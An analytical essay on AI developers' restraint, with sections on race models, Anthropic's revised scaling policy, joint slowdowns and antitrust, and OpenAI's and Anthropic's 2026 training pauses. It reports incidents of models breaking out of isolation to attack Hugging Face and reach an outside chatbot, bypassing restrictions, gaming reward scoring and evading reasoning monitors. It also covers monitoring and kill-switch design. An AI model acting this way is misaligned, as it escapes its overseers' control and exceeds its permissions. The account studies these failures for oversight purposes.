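Real companies don't fit the example exactly. They use similar tests and hire from one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, five companies would be no more dangerous than one. They also keep many decisions secret, so a company may not know that four others have already held back.

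The same problem occurs in reverse when any one party can block a project. If a project's true value is +1 and five reviewers each have a veto, at least one of them will wrongly block it 58% of the time. The blogger thezvi favours many veto points on the training, use and release of models, which would carry this risk. The risk may well be worth accepting for a release that nobody can reverse, but probably not for a tool that sorts invoices.

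### What race models add

Race models deal with companies that want to win, whereas the unilateralist's curse affects companies that all want the best outcome but misjudge it. In "Racing to the Precipice", first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

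In the model, a team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. Suppose the teams know each other's skills and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − *d*, compared with (1 − *e*) × *s* if it accepts defeat. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as *s* is no more than *d* / *e*, so the leader can raise its safety to that level without giving the runner-up a reason to cut its own.

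In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, with a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. The model also shows that extra teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that information about rivals can too. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to reduce safety.

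The effect of a refusal in this model depends on who refuses. If three fully hostile teams have skills of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the leader is ahead by 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader drops out, the next team leads by only 0.1 and the chance rises to 90%. If the runner-up drops out instead, the leader's advantage grows to 0.5 and the chance falls to 50%. If the weakest team drops out, the chance stays at 60%.

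This is the best theoretical case for a careful leader to stay in the race. But it relies on the strong assumption that somebody will certainly build the system and nobody can persuade the others to stop. The same argument also gives a leader who is far ahead a reason to slow down, since a large lead improves safety only if the company uses the extra time to take more care.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) treats safety as a collective action problem, in which each company would accept the burden of precautions if the others did too. Cooperation becomes more likely when companies trust each other to reciprocate, gain a lot if all are careful, and lose a lot if all are careless. It also becomes more likely when a company would lose little by being the only careful one and gain little by being careless while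 its rivals were careful. Companies can change some of these conditions, for example by working together on safety research or letting outsiders inspect them.

Two companies can also face different incentives. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a recent model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two competitors may both prefer to pause, both prefer to race, or both want to pause but fear that the other won't. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the time to catch up. This case ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is restricted. A company that hopes its competitors will also refuse should therefore publish the evidence that frightened it.

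### Three companies stop selling face recognition to police

The face-recognition withdrawals of June 2020 are a reasonable test of whether one company's refusal leads others to refuse. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its Rekognition software on 10 June, and Microsoft announced a ban on sales to US police departments the next day. Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in 2021.

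IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced their refusals within four days. IBM's probably made it harder for the other two to say nothing, but they might have acted around the same time anyway, because all three companies were reacting to the same events. The police killing of George Floyd in May had led to protests across the United States, and researchers and civil liberties groups had spent two years showing that facial recognition software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women.

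The companies that mattered most to the police did not join the refusals. Specialist suppliers such as NEC and Idemia, which already had much of this market, stayed in it. Clearview AI also stayed in the market. It had built its database by collecting billions of photographs from websites without asking the people in them, and its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for US police. Most police forces could therefore get a substitute immediately, and Clearview's was arguably worse for privacy than the withdrawn products.

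That sounds like the case of the careless rival in the table, but it is hard to show that the withdrawals increased the harm. Clearview had hundreds of police customers before June 2020, while IBM and Microsoft had few. Most police forces would probably have used the specialist companies anyway. The withdrawals removed some products from the market without obviously adding others, so their direct effect was most likely small, whether good or bad.

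The companies refused for a while to sell facial recognition to police, but this didn't change what most police could buy. The refusals might have had a larger indirect effect if they had led to a law, which was Microsoft's stated aim. Several cities restricted police use of the technology around that time, though San Francisco had done so a year earlier. Congress passed no national law in the years that followed. IBM later took a contract to build a biometrics system for the British government that would include face matching for police, arguing that this wasn't the general-purpose product it had given up.

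### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic has made the fullest use of the argument about competitors. Under its safety framework, first published in 2023, the company promised to stop developing or deploying a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which drops the promise to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

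Anthropic's reasoning is close to the race model. It treats the total risk from all developers as what matters to society. If one developer paused to install safeguards and others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added reasons based on experience. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would convince governments and rivals to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer claim that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Governments had also been slow to act. And a company working alone may be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as security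 against the most capable state hackers.

An appendix to the policy explains what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It delays as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
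| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | It matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk, and delays until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It makes a significant effort to match the safeguard, but doesn't necessarily delay |

Anthropic promises to wait when nobody would replace it, and when waiting wouldn't put it behind careless rivals. These conditions are logical but will rarely apply. One reckless company is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. If there were five relevant competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of making a strong safety argument, all five would do so only about a third of the time.

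The policy also limits the use of this argument. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because others pose the same risks, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, and describe its efforts to get governments to act. It must also admit when a model's risk is high in absolute terms. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the risk report without the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Other companies could usefully copy that rule, since it requires people outside the project to check an argument that almost any project team could use.

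### How good Anthropic's reasons are

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report that describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies deployment would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments and cite Anthropic.

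The old promise, however, was never as firm as many people believed. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency. The second version let it do so whenever another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it was unlikely to keep, and they note that no existing safeguard became weaker.

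Anthropic is right that a pause by one company does much less than a pause by all. But its argument differs from the case of George, whose job would have gone to someone else if he had refused it. Rivals' models would have existed whether or not Anthropic paused, so pausing would have removed Anthropic's own share of the risk. Its case for continuing therefore depends on the good it does by remaining a leading developer, mainly through research and influence.

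There is evidence that Anthropic has influenced others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and by early 2026 eleven companies had followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union drew on the same ideas in their rules. But a company with that much influence can also lead others to weaken their promises, so its influence is a reason to keep the pause as well as a reason to drop it. The people making the judgment also had an obvious interest in continuing.

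Anthropic has since revised the policy three times. According to Anthropic's log of changes (2026), version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. This answers readers who thought the policy had ruled out pauses, but it doesn't commit the company to pausing. Version 3.2, later that month, made a more substantial change by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, mostly refined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

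In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* added a conditional promise that the company would expect to slow down or pause if there were a way to verify that other leading developers had really done so. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The post does identify the weakness of any promise that depends on every rival, but it may prove too cynical, since the company later postponed the start of its next large training run without waiting for anyone else.

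### Calls to slow down together

If one company's refusal does little, companies could refuse together. In a statement signed in July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but thought that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

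His plan has three parts:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators were the only thing Anthropic promised regardless of what other companies did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) makes the fair criticism that being watched isn't the same as slowing down. But in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's terms, inspection is a sensible place to start because it gives rivals a reason to trust each other. It also puts a company at less of a disadvantage than a pause would if nobody follows.

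The four biggest developers responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators too. Endorsing a slower pace is easier than adopting one, however, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles: competition at home and from China, the companies' need for profit, and opposition from President Trump, who called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

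Any agreement also has to deal with cheating. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. *When AI builds itself* also says that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo. Limits on progress would therefore need inspectors inside data centres, and an agreement among American companies would provide no way to verify what happens in China.

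Companies could also respond to a rival's restraint with their own, without an agreement. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its own most capable new models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. He advised against announcing this, for legal reasons. Keeping it secret would make it much less useful, because a rival can't respond to restraint it doesn't know about. Anthropic released new versions of its top models on 9 November.

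### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have made more progress towards agreeing on common standards than on how fast to develop AI. In July Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, which the industry funds and a government agency supervises. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026).

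The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The lack of oversight is an important difference from the stockbrokers' model, and it wasn't entirely the companies' choice. 李's summary in Chinese, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator. The plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, and officials told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

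SAFA would support independent testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, spell out how companies should keep the promises they have made, and accredit auditors. None of these functions would let it stop a project. Common tests would still help with the unilateralist's curse, because companies would be comparing similar evidence. They would also make it harder for a project team to claim without proof that a rival is more careless.

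The gaps in membership could be serious. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA might cover them later if their models become capable enough. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If a standard binds only the companies that wanted it, any of them can still use the replaceability argument, that a competitor outside the standard would build whatever it declined to build.

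### When joint restraint breaks antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge some agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Others, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without that weighing. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output, and that a good safety reason probably wouldn't make it legal.

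In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers that stopped members from competing on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous designs, but the court ruled that the Sherman Act doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. The argument that competition makes AI dangerous sounds uncomfortably similar to the society's.

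The legal risk of an agreement also depends on its wording and structure. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow development together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it leaves out the joint slowdown that would solve the race. For this reason, Amodei wanted the government to mediate or issue a waiver. OpenAI disagreed that safety work had to wait. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the three companies needed no waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI meant common tests and Anthropic meant limits on speed.

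Within a week, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement, and several executives praising an essay on the same day is fairly weak evidence of one. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* gives the example of carmakers, who can each decide to add a safety feature before launching a new model but aren't allowed to agree that none of them will build faster cars.

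The suspicion behind the lawsuit is reasonable, because companies that lead a market gain from rules that slow everyone down or that newcomers can't afford to follow. The French developer Mistral accused some established companies of using the moment to strengthen their position, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same charge against Anthropic. The danger may be real even if the companies' motives are self-interested, but those motives are a good reason to have a public authority set the limits.

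The law currently permits a company to refuse a project alone, clearly enough, but competitors can undo that kind of refusal most easily. An agreement between companies to refuse might hold, but it carries legal risk. A law that imposed the same limits on every developer would avoid this problem, because the companies would be following a rule rather than making a deal with each other. Until such a law exists, a review body can still decide independently and publish its test results and reasons. Reviewers at other companies can then consider that evidence without any agreement between the companies.

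## Pausing research that is already under way

Stopping a project halfway is different from turning down a proposal, because by then the company has bought computing time and assigned staff, and it may have a partly trained model that can already do harm.

Money already spent shouldn't count in the decision, because stopping won't bring it back. But once it is spent, the company has less left to pay, so it gains more by continuing. Suppose a training run costs $500 million and produces a model worth $600 million, while reviewers put the expected harm to other people at $200 million. At the proposal stage, the company stands to gain $100 million, which is less than the harm, so the reviewers should decline the project. Once the company has spent $400 million, it can finish the same model for another $100 million. Finishing now gains $500 million, which outweighs the harm, although the model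 is no safer than before. Reviewers who only compare costs and benefits will therefore approve finishing a project like this even though they would have declined the proposal, and even if their arithmetic is correct.

Once research is under way, a pause is easier to justify than a refusal, because the company keeps most of what it has paid for. Developers save copies of a model as it trains and can restart from any of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company went back three days in the training of its Mythos Preview model because the model had started to game its scoring. During a pause, the company mainly loses time and the use of its equipment.

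Pausing a project also removes less of the danger than refusing to start it, because a halted training run leaves a model that the company has to guard against theft. The model can also do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. If the company stops only the training, its staff may go on testing the model or using it in their daily work.

### What a workable pause needs

A company should settle most of the details before anything has gone wrong. It needs five things:

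1. A trigger, written down before the work starts. People who are about to lose a month's work can usually find a reason why this warning is different. "Stop if the model reaches any outside computer" leaves them little to argue about, while "stop if we become concerned" leaves them plenty.
2. A named person who can stop the work without asking permission, and a deputy for nights and weekends. If several teams share the job, each may wait for the others.
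3. A defined scope. The order should list which training, testing and staff use must stop and what may continue. Safety researchers often need to run the model to find out what went wrong, so stopping everything can delay the repair.
4. Evidence required to resume. The company should decide what would be enough before the pressure to restart builds up, and somebody outside the project should judge whether the evidence meets that standard. A restart date is not evidence.
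5. A record of who stopped what and why, and of the evidence on which work restarted.

The trigger also has to produce few false alarms. If it goes off every week for harmless reasons, staff will learn to ignore it.

### OpenAI's three pauses

OpenAI stopped work on its models at least three times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes the earliest case. It involved a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use by staff, the model sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task, and OpenAI cut off access. The company gave no dates for the halt, but it had begun restoring access several weeks before the post, so the halt must have started before July.

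The next pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had stopped some training for two weeks. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) says the pause began in late July. On 20 September, a model that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet reached an outside chatbot during a test. The company stopped work again until 1 October.

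| | Halt to staff use | Two-week pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 20 July | 18 August | 25 September |
| What stopped | Staff access to one model | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, testing and tool-based use of the most capable models |
| What continued | Retraining the model and building new tests | Smaller training runs and tests | Tests in which AI agents attacked OpenAI's own defences |
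| Basis for restarting | New monitoring that missed only minor misbehaviour in a trial | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | A repair, then further attempts to break out |

The phrase "two-week pause" is a little misleading, because different work stopped for different lengths of time. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then checked the jobs one by one, and some resumed fairly quickly. Many jobs involving Astra, then an upcoming model, were still waiting on 18 August, and OpenAI gave priority to safety research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also still on hold.

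OpenAI's public descriptions of the September pause also differ slightly. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a stop to training, evaluation and tool-based use, but Kahn quotes a post by Micah Carroll, who leads part of OpenAI's preparedness work, saying that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped. Inference means running a model, with or without tools. A written order with a defined scope would have made clear which description was right.

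### Triggers and the power to stop

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls. This is the clearest case that year of OpenAI stopping research under a rule it had written beforehand.

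The wider two-week pause had apparently begun by then, so the break-in probably prompted it. Altman wrote at the time that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This principle is reasonable but too vague for an engineer to use in deciding when to stop a run.

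The problem in September was that it was unclear who should stop the run. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected the model's behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff were then confused about whether it should stop, and someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

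A month earlier, OpenAI had introduced a rule for its most serious alerts. The system calls the safety, security and research teams, and they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule covered the September alert, the teams were about two hours late. The rule is good because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure. It would probably work better if one person on each shift had to make the decision.

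In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that monitoring software can give the order itself, which should handle the obvious cases. People still have to decide the doubtful ones, and being able to halt output faster doesn't help while they decide.

### The evidence for restarting

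Before OpenAI gave staff access to the long-running model again, it tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test was sensible, but it covered only problems OpenAI had already seen. OpenAI published the result on 20 July. According to Kahn, it discovered the same day that its models were attacking Hugging Face. The attack grew out of an internal test, not staff use, so it doesn't show that the new safeguards failed, but it does show that a company may learn little about one setting from a good result in another.

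In September OpenAI set two conditions for restarting training. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own system further to look for others. Teams of AI agents found others, which the company fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then concluded it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a modest claim, because the company's best models can do things that are far from trivial. OpenAI partly made up for this by restarting on stricter terms. Business Standard reports that it intends to keep its most capable models off the internet during training until it has adequate safeguards against unapproved actions.

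OpenAI judged this evidence itself. In October, METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

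The public record is fairly detailed, but the disclosures came late. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. It also disclosed the halt to staff use and the two-week pause only after they had ended. The public could not question the evidence before work restarted in any of the three cases.

### What the pauses cost

In August OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a sum. The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models.

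The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its computing it monitors. At a 20% overhead, monitoring half of the computing it uses to run models would raise that total by about 10%, while monitoring a tenth would raise it by 2%. Either way, the monitoring continues after a pause ends, so in the long run OpenAI may spend more on it than the pause cost.

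### Stage reviews and safety cases

On 18 November OpenAI explained how it reviews a model's safety before moving it from research to staff use and then to release. In each review, the company assesses whether all the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. During research, OpenAI is less certain how a model will behave, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. Once more people have access, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

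Reviews between stages might not have prevented any of the incidents that led to the three pauses. OpenAI tested the long-running model before staff used it, but those tests didn't cover the ways it later misbehaved. The other two incidents happened during testing, when a model may not yet have had its first review.

Safety cases could help a company decide when to pause research, because they apply to the research itself. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. For a training run, it might begin with the claim that the model can't do serious damage outside the company. That claim would rest on smaller claims about isolation, monitoring and the model's behaviour, each supported by test results. If a later test contradicts one of those results, reviewers can see which part of the argument no longer holds and stop the run until somebody repairs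 it.

Raj reports that every research job at OpenAI in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. Researchers therefore need approval before they begin, whereas in the earlier cases OpenAI paused work only after something went wrong.

The protection this rule gives depends on who approves the arguments and how strictly. On 28 September, while its training was still paused, OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as those for aviation or nuclear power. Six weeks later it required them for ordinary research jobs, so the documents it approves probably fall well short of that ideal. Outsiders may soon learn more, because METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, under an agreement the company made with four evaluators in November, according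 to ITPro.

### Anthropic's freeze and its delay

Anthropic also stopped work several times in 2026, not always because of an incident. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks and scoring systems on which its models train, for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and allowed them back only after repairs. The freeze had a clear scope and condition for restarting, but the company later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings and left faulty environments in training.

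Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its own incidents in July. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by the end of August, when the company disclosed the pause. In mid-August, Anthropic had publicly argued that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. That argument is compatible with the pause, which applied to some kinds of training and not to whole models, but its readers could easily have concluded that nothing had stopped.

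On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its own security against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which makes six weeks a substantial delay.

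Strictly speaking, the delay is a postponement, because the main training run had not begun. Postponing is cheaper than stopping halfway, and the company can use the staff elsewhere. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Smaller research projects are continuing.

### What would count as a pause on principle

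OpenAI's pauses all followed incidents, and the company decided when to begin and end them. The two with known lengths lasted 14 and 11 days. The pauses still had some value, because an incident is evidence about a model, and a review should stop to examine new evidence. A short pause may be enough if the repair is quick. But in each case OpenAI had already assumed that it would continue, and was working out how to do so safely.

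Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called such pauses a good first step in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). He said the industry needs predictable slowdowns that others can verify, not just ad hoc decisions.

A company pausing on principle would stop the research until it met a condition it had announced beforehand, even if nothing had yet gone wrong. Meeting the condition might take years or never happen. The company could decide alone whether it had met the condition and still be acting on principle, but outsiders would have little reason to believe it. A fixed condition can also turn out to be poorly defined, as Anthropic found with its capability thresholds.

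OpenAI came closest when it put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of how its models behave. eWeek noted in August that OpenAI had given no date for resuming. But the hold followed an incident, and OpenAI alone would decide when it had enough evidence.

Anthropic's delay until January didn't follow an incident, but the condition for ending it is loose. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Amodei promised to extend it "if we are not satisfied" with progress. He also announced an experiment that fits the description better, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained, more capable model to help develop its successors. Unlike the other pauses, this one would begin whether or not anyone was worried. It is much shorter than the initial 60 to 90 days he proposed in his call for mandatory rules.

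Research that uses AI to build better AI may be the best candidate for a much longer pause. OpenAI has written that whether to pursue such rapid progress must depend on keeping humans in control and on "informed democratic choices". Better isolation and monitoring may help with control, but they are no substitute for a democratic choice. A company that took this condition literally would hold back from the work until some public body had decided, even if all its safeguards were working. In his November essay, Amodei called for regulators with the power to block training inside companies as well as releases. Such a regulator could make that decision, and it, rather than the company that wants to resume work, would also decide whether to restart.

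## Deciding whether to release a finished model

Once a model has come through training, somebody has to decide who may use it, and there are several answers between everyone and nobody. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on release policy at OpenAI, described six levels of access in "The Gradient of Generative AI Release" (2023). At one end nobody outside the developer can touch the model, and at the other anyone can download it together with the data and code behind it. A review body mostly chooses among these:

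| Choice | What people miss out on | Who can examine the model | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release through the company's own service | Very little | Anyone, but only from outside | Yes, though customers may rely on it by then |
| Open weights | Nothing | Anyone, inside and out | No |
| Restricted access | Whatever the people left out would have done with it | The chosen users | Yes, if the model stays on the company's computers |
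| Staged release | Some months of use | More people at each stage | It can stop before the next stage |
| Internal use only | Everything except what staff make with it | Staff and invited evaluators | Yes |
| No use | Everything, including safety research on the model | Nobody | Yes, if it keeps a copy |

Sharing a model's weights with a select group can be as irreversible as publishing them. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum.

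OpenAI was more careful with its open-weight model. In July 2025 it delayed the release for the second time because Altman wanted more safety tests and a closer look at high-risk areas, as Somatirtha reported in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*. Before the model came out that August, OpenAI's researchers retrained a copy to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy stayed below the company's threshold for High capability. This is the right test for a release nobody can undo, since an attacker with the weights can retrain them too.

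The value of a staged release depends on what the company can learn at each stage. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. A trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including even one example, and raising that chance to 95% takes 30,000 conversations. A small first stage will therefore catch common faults but miss rare ones, and it may miss deliberate misuse if it doesn't include the people who would misuse the model.

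Restricting access to a model can also do harm, because a hospital without access faces the same attackers as one with access but has worse tools to defend itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), developers that choose which defenders get their best models have become a new centre of power in computer security.

### From a test result to a decision

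OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026, under the rules of its April 2025 framework, shows how a developer applies a capability threshold in deciding to release a model.

1. **Test.** OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. It is looking for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It treats any test result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw the ability out. In early August, Astra's tests found large advances in coding and hacking.
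2. **Compare with the threshold.** A model has High hacking ability if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. By the start of September it had concluded that Astra was there.
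3. **Apply safeguards.** Against misuse, OpenAI recognises three kinds of argument: the model refuses dangerous requests and resists tricks, monitoring catches abusers in time, or the people with access can be trusted. For Astra it relied partly on refusals. The model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also kept the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.
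4. **Judge the residual risk.** The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. The evidence on Astra was mixed. OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, but also found that it could evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers instructed it to.
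5. **Decide.** Management has the last word, subject to the board. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying subscribers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

An attacker can make repeated attempts against a model with a refusal rate of 91.5%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and many would fail for the same reason, but a company still can't rely on refusals alone.

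The less convincing part of the process is the standard that the safeguards had to meet. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough at that level. It hadn't yet done so, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, and the new version of the framework was still unfinished in the middle of August. OpenAI therefore had to decide what would be enough while a valuable model was on hold. It may still have set a demanding standard, but people in this situation often talk themselves into a lower one, and the 2025 test, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, has no numerical threshold.

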